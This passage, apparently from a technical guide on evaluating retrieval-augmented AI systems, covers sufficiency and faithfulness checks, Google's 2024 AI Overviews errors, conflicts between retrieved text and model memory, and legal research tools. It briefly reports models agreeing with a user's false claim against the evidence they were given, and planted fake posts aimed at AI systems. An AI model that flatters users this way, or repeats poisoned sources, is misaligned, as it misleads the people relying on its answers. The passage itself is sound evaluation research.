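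This much text may not fit into a check. The papers that Fischer and colleagues' agent reads are typically 15,000 to 35,000 tokens long. At about four characters per token, the longest are 140,000 characters, so one alone would exceed Bedrock's limit for the grounding source. The developer then has to choose which parts to send, and if they leave out the supporting paragraph, the check will fail in the same way as with an incomplete log.

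An agent's final answer may also be several steps away from the source. In Fischer and colleagues' system, a separate reading agent reads each paper and passes a short result to the main model. The reading agent has to quote a supporting sentence, but it misinterpreted that sentence in about 9% of the cases where it gave an answer. If the log contains only the short result, the final answer can match it and still repeat the mistake. An earlier version of the system summarised passages before the model answered, and the summaries left out numbers needed to answer the questions. To find errors like these, an operator has to log the original text and check each step against it.

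Checking each of an agent's steps while the user waits can be slow. If each check took half a second, 30 steps would add 15 seconds. But if the operator checks only the final answer, the agent may already have acted on an earlier mistake, for example by cancelling the wrong order.

Even with a complete log, the support check can miss an error if the agent reads the wrong document. Fischer and colleagues describe a model that invents a DOI (the code that identifies a published paper) that happens to belong to a different, real paper. The agent reads that paper and quotes it accurately, so the answer passes the check. Their system can record every DOI that appears in neither the user's message nor an earlier tool result, which gives a reviewer a list of suspicious cases.

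## Google's sufficient-context study: when the retrieved text does not hold the answer

Ragas, HHEM and Bedrock's grounding check all need a finished answer. Suppose the online shop's assistant retrieves only the page about packing parcels and answers "30 days". These checks should flag the answer, but they don't show whether the model overlooked a page that gave the limit or was never given one. The operator would fix the first fault by changing the model or its instructions, and the second by changing the search.

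*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly by Google researchers, compared the retrieved text only with the question and left out the answer.

### What counts as sufficient

A retrieved context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is some answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to Q. For example, if Q asks where someone was born, A′ has to be a place.

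A support check tests whether the context supports a particular answer, while the sufficiency test only requires that a supported answer exists. If the retrieved page gives a limit of 30 days, the context is sufficient whether the assistant answers "30 days" or "90 days".

A passage can also be relevant without being sufficient. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question asking which laboratory housed the room 404 that gave the web error "404 Page Not Found" its name. A passage explaining that the error appears when a page has moved or the user has mistyped the address is highly relevant, but it is insufficient because it does not name a laboratory.

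The definition deliberately lets the context contain a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues wanted a test that works while a system is running, when nobody has a gold answer to compare with. They also didn't want their results to depend on mistakes in the gold answers of existing benchmarks. The shop's pages show the consequences for a customer who asks how long they have to return shoes:

| Retrieved text | Sufficient? | Reason |
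|---|---|---|
| New policy page (30 days) | Yes | It gives a time limit |
| Old policy page (60 days) | Yes | It gives a time limit, though an outdated one |
| Page about packing parcels | No | It gives no time limit |
| Both policy pages, without dates | No | They conflict, and nothing shows which one applies |

Adding the correct page to the outdated one makes a sufficient context insufficient. This is a useful warning, but the operator gets it only if the search returns both pages.

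The same rule applies to ambiguous text. If the question is "What country does Ali live in?" and the context contains only "Ali lives in Paris", the context is insufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it is sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France. The reader may use common knowledge to interpret the text, but may not invent connections. For example, a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born.

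### The automatic rater

To label questions in bulk, Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading Google model in 2024. The prompt contains the question, its date, the retrieved text and one worked example. The model first lists the smaller questions it must settle, including any arithmetic and any assumption hidden in the question. It answers them, then gives a label of 1 (sufficient) or 0 (insufficient).

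People labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts. The researchers made the set difficult by including contexts that mention the right names without giving the answer. Gemini, which did not see the gold answer, agreed with the human label in 93.0% of cases, or 87.0% without the worked example. A trained detector that tested whether the context supported the gold answer reached 82.6%, and searching the context for the gold answer reached 80.9%. With only 115 cases, Gemini's accuracy with the worked example could be from about 87% to 96% on similar questions.

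The researchers then ran the rater on three popular benchmarks. It rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, which require combining several facts. This was surprising because the researchers had used only the questions meant to be answerable, along with the passages Musique supplies for them. On FreshQA, where people had chosen web pages to support each answer, it rated 22.6% of contexts insufficient. A developer who scores only the final answers on such a benchmark may blame the model for errors that closer reading could not have prevented.

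### Right answers without enough text

The strongest models in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to model memory. They also found correct answers to yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, and to questions where the text supplied one needed fact and the model had to supply another. One question required knowing that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The context named Mickey's original voice actor but did not mention that the game belongs to the series. Some cases were errors by the rater or by the model that graded the answers.

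The 35% to 62% range depends heavily on the questions. The researchers also hand-labelled 115 cases, chosen to depend on the context. When the context was insufficient in these cases, five models answered correctly only 8% to 23% of the time, declined to answer 50% to 73% of the time, and answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time. An assistant that answers from a company's private documents probably faces questions more like these, because a model can't have memorised unpublished policies.

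Retrieved text also seemed to make models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Some of that drop is desirable, since retrieval makes many questions answerable. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first figure covers all the questions and the second only those whose retrieved text was insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the text itself may account for less than the full increase.

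### Deciding when to abstain

The obvious remedy is to make the system abstain whenever the rater finds the context insufficient. On the three benchmarks, this would have thrown away the correct answers along with the wrong ones. Joren and colleagues instead combined two signals:

- **Sufficiency.** FLAMe, a cheaper rater with 24 billion parameters, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
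- **Confidence.** The answering model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was right. For closed models, where so many calls would cost too much, they asked once for the two likeliest answers and their probabilities.

A simple statistical model, logistic regression, uses the two signals to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong. The operator chooses a cut-off, and the system abstains if the risk is above it. The model must be trained on past questions with gold answers, but it does not need gold answers in live use.

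The result is measured by coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct). If an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions and 54 of those answers are correct, its coverage is 70% and its selective accuracy is 77%. A stricter cut-off usually lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy.

Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, another benchmark that requires several facts, the gain was over 5% at about 70% coverage. Gemma showed no gain on Musique, where it got only 18.4% of questions right and its own confidence already predicted most of its errors.

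Training a model to abstain was less effective. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. After training, the model abstained on 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

All of this relies on a yes-or-no label, which doesn't suit every question. If a customer asks how long they have to return shoes and who pays the postage, and the page covers only the time limit, the assistant should answer the first part and abstain on the second. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that earlier studies score one answer per question, so they don't measure whether an assistant does this. *CLADE* (2026) describes a related case, in which a passage narrows down the answer without settling it. The original definition groups such passages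 with useless ones.

### RINSE

Newer models still have this problem. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (September 2026), Chen, Hua and Xiao tested 12 open models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and they refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. Phi-4, which answered the fewest questions with insufficient evidence, refused 18.3% of those with sufficient evidence. All 12 models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models.

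Results like these depend on how researchers make the evidence insufficient. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models clearly told to abstain answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing. When the context included a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%. A sufficiency check would often not help in the second case, because a context that supports a wrong answer can still count as sufficient.

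Chen, Hua and Xiao built their test cases in pairs. In one pair, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. In the sufficient version, one passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his year of birth as 1969. The insufficient version replaces the second passage with one about an award the film won in 2019. The passages still concern the right film and contain a year, but not the director's year of birth.

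Their detector, RINSE, tries to tell such versions apart before any model writes an answer. It adds up three signals:

1. **Coverage of the question.** RINSE cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the best match for each among the passages. In the insufficient version, the words about the director's birth have no good match.
2. **A possible answer.** A small question-answering model looks in each passage for a piece of text that it rates above "no answer". This catches passages that discuss the topic without offering an answer.
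3. **The passages together.** A language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question and up to five of the most relevant passages at once. RINSE compares its activations with a pattern learned from other sufficient and insufficient examples. This helps when the answer is spread over two passages, as it is for the *Parasite* question.

Sets with more passages tend to score higher regardless of what the passages contain, so RINSE corrects each of the three signals for the number of passages, then adds them with equal weight.

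Each signal fails in some cases. The second signal did no better than chance on a dataset of invented news stories, because the articles were still full of plausible names and dates after the researchers had removed the needed fact. On that dataset, the first signal alone scored 0.799, better than all three together (0.773).

Across six datasets, RINSE scored 0.837, compared with 0.784 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna using Joren and colleagues' prompt. The score is the share of pairs in which the sufficient version gets the higher rating, with ties counted as half right, so guessing would score 0.5. This measure favours RINSE, which gives finely graded scores. GPT-6 Luna could answer only yes or no, and it gave both versions the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. When its labels differed, they were therefore in the right order at least about 88% of the time. RINSE is better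 at ranking, but the comparison doesn't show that it would make better yes-or-no decisions.

RINSE's clear advantage is that it takes about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to run on every question. As a filter in front of the 12 models, it reduced the share of insufficient cases that they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%. It also blocked some answers that had enough evidence, reducing the share of sufficient cases that the models answered from 86.1% to 78.3%.

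### Searching again

A system that detects missing information can search again before declining to answer. Google now sells this as part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medication and the diet. An agent compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, finds nothing about allergies, and requests a new search for terms such as "rashes" or "adverse events".

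Google's system answered 90.1% of 824 test questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections. Google reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard RAG, but these come from the whole system, which also plans the search and rewrites the question. The test compared every response with a reference answer, so it didn't measure how the system responds when the documents don't contain the answer. If a patient's file contains nothing about allergies, for example, the system should tell the doctor that the file doesn't mention any, not that the patient had no reactions.

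Evidence from another system suggests that repeated searching can make this error more likely. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gave 27 models access to the wiki of the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025, and asked them 300 questions about features that the wiki documented only later. The table shows how often the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer, and how accurately they answered 700 other questions that the old wiki covered.

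| Set-up | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The extra searches added almost no accuracy and reduced correct abstention by ten percentage points. In one case, a model rightly abstained after one search on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Thakur and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the additional passages from that of the prompt, which asked the model whether it had enough to answer but not whether it should answer at all. Larger and newer models did not abstain correctly more often.

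In many failures, the model denied that the thing in question existed. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives (four points). The old wiki listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. A Qwen model replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item" and so gives none. The retrieved pages don't support that claim, because a list from March can't show what the game contains in September, but a lenient judge might accept it.

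The improvement from no retrieval to one search is compatible with Joren and colleagues' finding that models abstain less with retrieved text. Thakur and colleagues counted abstentions only on questions that the models could not answer, while Joren and colleagues counted them on all questions, including many that retrieval had made answerable.

### Documents the search never returned

A context can be sufficient but one-sided. Suppose a clinic's collection contains a small early trial that found a migraine drug works and a larger, later trial that found it doesn't. A doctor asks whether the drug works, and the system retrieves only the early trial. The context is sufficient because it supports a plausible answer, and the assistant's answer, "Yes, it reduced the number of attacks", is faithful to it. Checks for sufficiency and faithfulness can't reveal the problem because they examine only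 what the system retrieved.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) points out that an answer can be incomplete even when every retrieved document is relevant. It therefore evaluates the documents as a set, by whether they contain the distinct pieces of information needed to answer the question. This requires a list of those pieces, which people can prepare for a benchmark but not for every live question.

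Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, try to do without the list. They work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, whose research assistants search news, internal research and regulatory filings. In their example, an assistant answers a question about a central bank's announcement from the official statement and the main news story. The same collection also holds the bank's new economic projections, the press conference and the dissenting votes, which the search missed. Re:CAP looks for such omissions by asking further questions of the same search system:

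1. Run the assistant as usual and keep its answer and the retrieved documents.
2. Have a language model list the topics in the answer, then add any topics that appear in the retrieved documents but not in the answer. The second part ensures that the audit blames the search only for what the search missed. The model also lists the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer.
3. Have the model write five new questions about relevant topics that are not on the list. Each must contain one of the listed names, numbers or dates, which keeps it close to the subject.
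4. Send the new questions to the search system and collect up to 50 documents for each.
5. Have a judge model compare each new document with the list of topics. It labels the document as a new topic, a new aspect of a listed topic, redundant, irrelevant or contradictory. The first two labels count as gaps.
6. Add the gaps to the list and repeat from step 3. Stop when a round finds nothing new, after three rounds, or when the list reaches 50 topics.

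### What the audit found

Joshi and colleagues first tested Re:CAP on benchmarks that list the relevant documents for each question. On Musique, Re:CAP found 90.1% of the relevant documents while looking at an average of 238 documents per question. The top 500 results for the original question contained 77.2%. In another test, the researchers removed relevant passages from the first set of results, and Re:CAP found at least 98% of them again.

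On a collection of Covid-19 research with hundreds of relevant papers per question, Re:CAP found 22.1% of the relevant papers, slightly fewer than the 24.1% in the top 500 results of an ordinary keyword search. But 48% of the relevant papers Re:CAP found were missing from those 500 results. On two other benchmarks, the equivalent figures were 9% and 29%. The new questions therefore lead to documents that the operator wouldn't reach by reading further down the original results.

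The researchers also ran 200 real questions through each of two live systems at the bank, which search about 123 million and 70 million passages. Nearly every question had at least one gap. Three annotators read 180 documents that the judge had marked as gaps, without knowing its labels, and found that 73.9% added relevant information missing from the original answer. This is a fairly good result for the judge's positive verdicts, but it doesn't measure how many gaps the audit missed, because the annotators saw only documents that the audit had reported.

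"Adds information" is also an easy standard to meet. One user asked why the share price of the software company Tyler Technologies had fallen. The assistant named government budget cuts, disappointing earnings and slower sales. The audit added the company's plan to buy back shares, an acquisition and the risk of cyberattacks. A thorough analyst might want all three, but the answer wasn't misleading without them. If almost every answer has such gaps, someone still has to decide which ones matter.

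Re:CAP is less suited to the migraine example than its purpose suggests. Some of its questions ask for evidence against the original answer, but the judge discards any document it labels contradictory, so the larger trial might never appear in the report. The judge could also label that trial redundant, because Re:CAP defines topics by the kind of information, and "results of clinical trials" would already be on the list. An operator worried about one-sided answers should keep the contradictory documents and have someone read them first.

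Auditing each question took hundreds of calls to a language model, at a median cost of about $1.70 on the live systems and a maximum of $24.86. Joshi and colleagues recommend auditing a sample of questions regularly, especially before changing the search system, and comparing each audit with the previous one. On one benchmark, switching to a smaller model made the audit 4.6 times cheaper and reduced the share of relevant documents it found by only half a percentage point.

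The audit can find only documents that are in the collection. If nobody at the clinic had added the larger trial, Re:CAP would report no gap for it, however many questions it used. The clinic would need a search outside its collection, or a specialist who knew of the trial, to discover the omission.

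## Google AI Overviews in 2024: answers faithful to a false source

A web page can answer a question completely and still be false. Google's AI Overviews produced well-known examples in May 2024, when the feature launched for everyone in the United States. A language model writes these short answers, which appear above the ordinary search results, from web pages that Google's search engine finds, and adds links to some of them. Within days, users were sharing overviews with advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza.

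### Rocks and glue

When users asked how many rocks they should eat, an overview recommended at least one small rock a day. It attributed the advice to geologists, as The Journal reported, and linked to the website of ResFrac, a geological software company. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) reproduced the opening of a satirical article from The Onion because the article's photograph showed one of the company's advisers. The excerpt suggested hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream, but it was not labeled as satire.

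Google's AI Overview responded to a search about cheese sliding off pizza by suggesting adding "⅛ cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce to give it more tackiness". In *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*, Ettinger traced the advice to an 11-year-old joke on the forum Reddit.

Google replied in a blog post that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other language-model products might, because it builds them to show only information that top web results back up. It attributed most errors to misinterpreting queries or the language on web pages, or to a lack of good information. Hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Few serious pages discuss the question, so the overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites that did.

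If hallucination means making a claim that the retrieved text doesn't support, this explanation fits the rocks and glue answers. It doesn't establish that overviews generally match their sources, and a 2026 audit found some that were correct but didn't match their sources. Google gave no accuracy rate, writing only that it was on par with featured snippets, an older search feature. The one figure it published, fewer than one content policy violation per 7 million unique queries, covers harmful or obscene material, not false answers in general.

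### Checking the glue answer

An operator could check the glue answer with Ragas' method, using the Reddit comment as the retrieved context. Morris (2024) reports in *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* that the answer matched the comment almost word for word.

| Claim in the answer | Basis in the comment | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| You can add glue to pizza sauce | It recommends this to make the cheese stick | Yes |
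| The amount is about ⅛ cup | It gives the same amount | Yes |
| The glue should be non-toxic | It accepts any glue that is non-toxic | Yes |
| Glue makes the sauce tackier | It promises extra tackiness | Yes |

The faithfulness score is 4/4, or 1. Retrieving ordinary pizza recipes as well would probably not change the score, because recipes don't warn against glue and so don't contradict the comment.

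The other checks also miss the error. The comment counts as sufficient context because it offers a way to stop the cheese sliding. The context-removal test would probably produce a large gap, since a model that hadn't read the comment would be unlikely to suggest glue. Answers based on planted documents, such as the fake posts that Reddit users discussed feeding to AI systems in February 2024, also pass because they match the text.

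An LLM judge might still reject the answer because it learned in training that glue is not food. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how closely judges keep to a text, using reference answers instead of retrieved passages. They replaced the right reference answer with a wrong one and told the judges to grade against it. Judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference. On science questions with randomly chosen swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading against the given reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

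A judge like GPT-4o might therefore catch the glue error by departing from its instructions, but it might also reject an answer based on a shop's unusual returns policy. A judge that follows its instructions more closely is more likely to accept both answers.

### Presidents who graduated after their deaths

Another overview answered a question about which US presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Morris reports that it gave 2005 as the graduation year of Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845. It also listed 1953 and 1974 as graduation years for William Harrison, who died in 1841.

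The source was a real university page, UW Alumni's *Presidential Badgers*, which lists graduates who share presidents' names. Its introduction jokes that 13 US presidents attended the university, adds "Well, sort of", and explains that the list gives the graduation years of "alumni with presidential names". The third entry is "Andrew Jackson, Class of 2005".

Suppose a system cuts this page into chunks of 100 words, as Lewis and colleagues did with Wikipedia. The introduction is about 90 words, so the first chunk ends partway through the first entry, on John Adams. The second chunk contains Andrew Jackson's entry without the explanation. A checker that reads the whole page should reject the claim that President Jackson graduated in 2005, but one that reads only the second chunk could easily accept it, especially if the system attaches the page's title to each chunk.

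Morris blames the AI for not reading the explanation. If the model had received the explanation and overlooked it, the answer was unfaithful to the retrieved context and an ordinary check should flag it. If the model had received only the list, the answer was arguably faithful to the context but not to the page. Running both checks helps to tell these faults apart:

| Check against the chunks | Check against the whole page | Likely explanation |
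|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The rest of the page changes the meaning |
| Fails | Fails | The model misread the text or invented something |
| Fails | Passes | The support is in a part of the page that the model didn't receive |
| Passes | Passes | The answer matches the page, but the page may be false |

Checking whole pages takes more computation, and Chen and colleagues found that detectors become less accurate on long texts. Attaching each page's introduction to all of its chunks takes less computation than checking whole pages and would have been enough here.

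Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) describes a similar error, in which an overview repeated the false claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim. The source, an academic text titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?", debunked the claim. Checking the overview against the full text should have caught the error.

### What Google changed

Google made more than a dozen technical changes and described a sample of them. These acted on which sources the overviews could use and which queries received an overview:

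| Change | Acts on |
|---|---|
| Include less satire and humour | Sources |
| Use less user-generated content where it could give misleading advice | Sources |
| Detect nonsensical queries and show no overview for them | Queries |
| Show fewer overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful | Queries |
| Further restrict when overviews appear for health questions | Queries |

A stricter comparison with the retrieved pages would not have stopped the rocks or glue answers, because both matched their sources. Google improved its algorithms or removed the response in the small number of cases where an overview misread a page.

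Filtering sources by type is imprecise. Google points out that forums often contain authentic first-hand information, so using them less also loses good answers. A filter that classified whole websites would have let the rocks article through, because ResFrac's website is neither a forum nor a satirical publication.

In June, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reported that The Verge had asked how much glue to put on pizza and received the same advice, this time with a link to a Business Insider article about the original mistake. An article that reports bad advice also contains it, so a careless reader or a model can mistake the quotation for a recommendation. Fortune's reporters tried similar searches and got no overview. The marketing company BrightEdge found that the share of search results with overviews had fallen from 84% to 15%, but Google disputed these figures,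 saying the sample was not representative.

### Following the retrieved text

A language model has probably learned in training that people shouldn't eat glue. Researchers disagree about whether a model should follow the retrieved text, override it, or report the conflict when the text contradicts what the model has learned.

The argument for following the retrieved text is that a model's memory may be old or incomplete, and can't be relied on for details such as a particular shop's returns policy. A model that relied on its memory instead would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

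Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, strengthen the influence of the text while the model writes. For each token, the model calculates one set of probabilities from the question and the documents (p₁) and another from the documents alone (p₂). Both calculations include the answer so far. The method combines them as

q(i) ∝ p₁(i)^(1/(1+ρ)) × p₂(i)^(ρ/(1+ρ))

Here *i* is a possible next token and ρ sets the extra weight given to the documents. If ρ is 0, the result is ordinary RAG.

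Suppose the retrieved page gives 60 days, and the model is choosing between "30" and "60". It assigns "60" a probability of 0.40 given the question and the page, and 0.90 given the page alone. If ρ is 1, the combined probability is 0.71, so "60" becomes the likelier answer. This improves the answer if the page is current but makes it wrong if it is the shop's old page.

The method increases ρ when the two sets of probabilities disagree and reduces it when the search system's relevance scores are low. Shihab and colleagues do not intend the relevance adjustment to verify facts. The glue comment would probably get a high relevance score because it is about cheese sliding off pizza.

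Pressing a model to follow the text can also make it misread the text. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, tested models on passages that contradicted their memory, and counted the passage's answer as correct. They distinguish two types of error:

- In an over-confidence error, the model ignores the passage and gives the answer it remembers.
- In an incorrect-match error, the model gives up its remembered answer but takes the wrong information from the passage. For example, it might give a shop's 14-day limit for reporting damage as the limit for returns.

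The table shows how often each occurred on two datasets, MuSiQue and SQuAD.

| Method | Over-confidence: MuSiQue / SQuAD | Incorrect match: MuSiQue / SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 13.6% / 16.4% | 5.2% / 7.1% |
| Prompts that favour the passage | 9% / 9% | 6.4% / 14.1% |
| Adjusted token probabilities | 7.3% / 9% | 14.3% / 16.4% |

Adjusting the probabilities almost halved the over-confidence errors but more than doubled the incorrect matches. The two types together rose from 18.8% to 21.6% on MuSiQue and from 23.5% to 25.4% on SQuAD. Prompting reduced the total to 15.4% on MuSiQue and 23.1% on SQuAD.

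Zhang and colleagues' FaithfulRAG method has the model list relevant facts from its training. It then finds the passages closest to those facts and has the model reason about any differences before answering. This reduced over-confidence errors by 6.8 percentage points and incorrect matches by 1.6. But because the passage's answer always counted as correct, these results don't show whether FaithfulRAG would resist a false source.

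### Overriding the text

The case for overriding the text is clearest when it recommends something dangerous. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) used 203 medical questions with reports of the clinical trials that answered them. The researchers replaced the treatment in each question and its trial reports with a nonsense word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They then asked nine models whether the "treatment" worked, with "uncertain" as an option.

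The models chose "uncertain" more often when they were not given the trial reports. When given the reports, they mostly accepted the altered evidence, about as readily for poisons as for nonsense words. One model suggested that a SIM card might be some kind of flat, absorbable material. Even when urged to be sceptical, the models answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the false treatments than for the real ones.

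Mo and colleagues consider it unclear when models should override such evidence. A model that rejects surprising text may also reject a new trial that overturns the accepted view, or a shop's real but unusual policy.

Models also have difficulty ignoring the text when they should. In *Task Matters* (2025), models continued to use both the context and their memory even when the task called for only one of them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on memory-based tasks fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a plausible contradiction.

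How often models follow false text depends greatly on how researchers write it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares two experiments. In one, which only swapped names in a passage, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent false evidence, models followed the text 96% of the time. Most crude tests therefore understate the danger of a well-written false page.

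### When the user is wrong

Sometimes the retrieved text is right and the user contradicts it. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave 16 configurations of small open models a summary of facts about a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi. After two ordinary questions, the user made a false claim. For example, the Chicago summary listed no supermarkets, but the user praised the neighbourhood's easy access to them.

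Each configuration answered ten times per city and earned a point each time it rejected the claim using evidence from the summary, or half a point for a partial correction. The two Gemma 4 configurations scored 22.5 and 23 out of 30, the Qwen3 models 10 to 20.5, the Llama models 2 to 6.5 and the Gemma 3 models 1 to 4. One Llama model correctly reported that there were no supermarkets, then accepted the user's claim in eight of ten conversations.

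Together, the models earned 65% of the possible points in Chicago, 43% in Paris and only 14% in Hanoi. The Hanoi user claimed that hardly anyone lived in the Old Quarter, although the summary gave about 40,500 residents per square kilometre. Many models supported the false claim by citing the summary's general caveat that resident counts can be very low in commercial districts.

Perez interprets these failures as prior beliefs overriding the context. But the user stated the false belief, so the models may instead have been agreeing with the user.

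The benchmark also labels each claim by its source and its correctness. In one example, the summary lists 79 restaurants. The claim "over 90 restaurants" is a misreading of that figure, "three metro stations" is an invention, and a neighbourhood name comes from the model's memory but is correct. A strict faithfulness check would flag all three claims without showing that the neighbourhood name is correct.

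### Reporting the conflict

A model can also report to the user when its memory conflicts with the retrieved text. The user can then investigate, and the operator doesn't have to decide in advance which to trust. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, argue that a model should report such conflicts and make clear which information comes from the document and which from its memory.

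The researchers selected 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that five models could reliably answer, and generated documents arguing for a wrong answer to each. In multiple-choice tests on these and two existing datasets, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, the reasoning mentioned it more often than the answers did. Chat interfaces often hide that reasoning, so the user may never see the warning.

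In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the document, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible errors but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to notice. The models occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct, so warnings can also mislead users.

A separate system may detect more conflicts. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports an F1 of 88.7% for conflict detection on a dataset of constructed conflicts, compared with 58.6% for a competing method. The system also adds notes about conflicts to its answers. Its correctness score fell by 2.2% to 2.5% without these notes, so some of its measured advantage may come from the LLM judge giving structured answers higher scores.

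A faithfulness check can penalise a model for a useful warning. Suppose an assistant replies, "A Reddit comment suggests adding glue, but glue is not food." The comment supports the first claim but not the second, so the answer scores 1/2 under Ragas' definition, while the original glue answer scores 1. An operator who wants models to report conflicts has to score such warnings separately.

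## Legal research tools: real sources that do not govern the question

A court opinion can be genuine and still be the wrong source for a lawyer's question. A later court may have overruled it, or it may come from a court whose decisions don't bind the judge in the case. A research tool that relies on such an opinion can give wrong advice even if it repeats the opinion accurately.

In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues measured how often commercial legal tools made this and other errors (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The tools' makers were then advertising RAG as the solution to invented cases, which had already embarrassed several lawyers in court.

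### Three tools and 202 questions

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. The researchers tested three of these companies' products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only articles about legal practice written by the company's lawyers.

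The 202 questions fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, some from preparation materials for the bar exam
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, for example because courts disagree or a case has been overruled
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels.

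The researchers registered the questions publicly before the evaluation, so they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. They graded every answer by hand. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the original grades, regraded 48 answers and gave 41 of them the same grade.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
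| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Just over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4, which answered without retrieval, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The journal version of Magesh and colleagues' study has the same headline figures as the 2024 preprint. Both versions give Westlaw's accuracy as 42% in the introduction and 41% in the results.

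Ask Practical Law AI's low hallucination rate is misleading because the tool rarely gave a complete answer. Hallucinations appeared in about 21% of Lexis+ AI's complete answers, 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors.

### What the study meant by "grounded"

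The researchers graded each response for correctness, and then graded the correct ones for how well their citations supported them. These are their sample responses to the question whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Response | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |
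| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |

A response counted as incorrect if it contained any false statement, but it could still count as correct if it covered only part of the question. "Hallucinated" therefore means that the response contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source for a true one.

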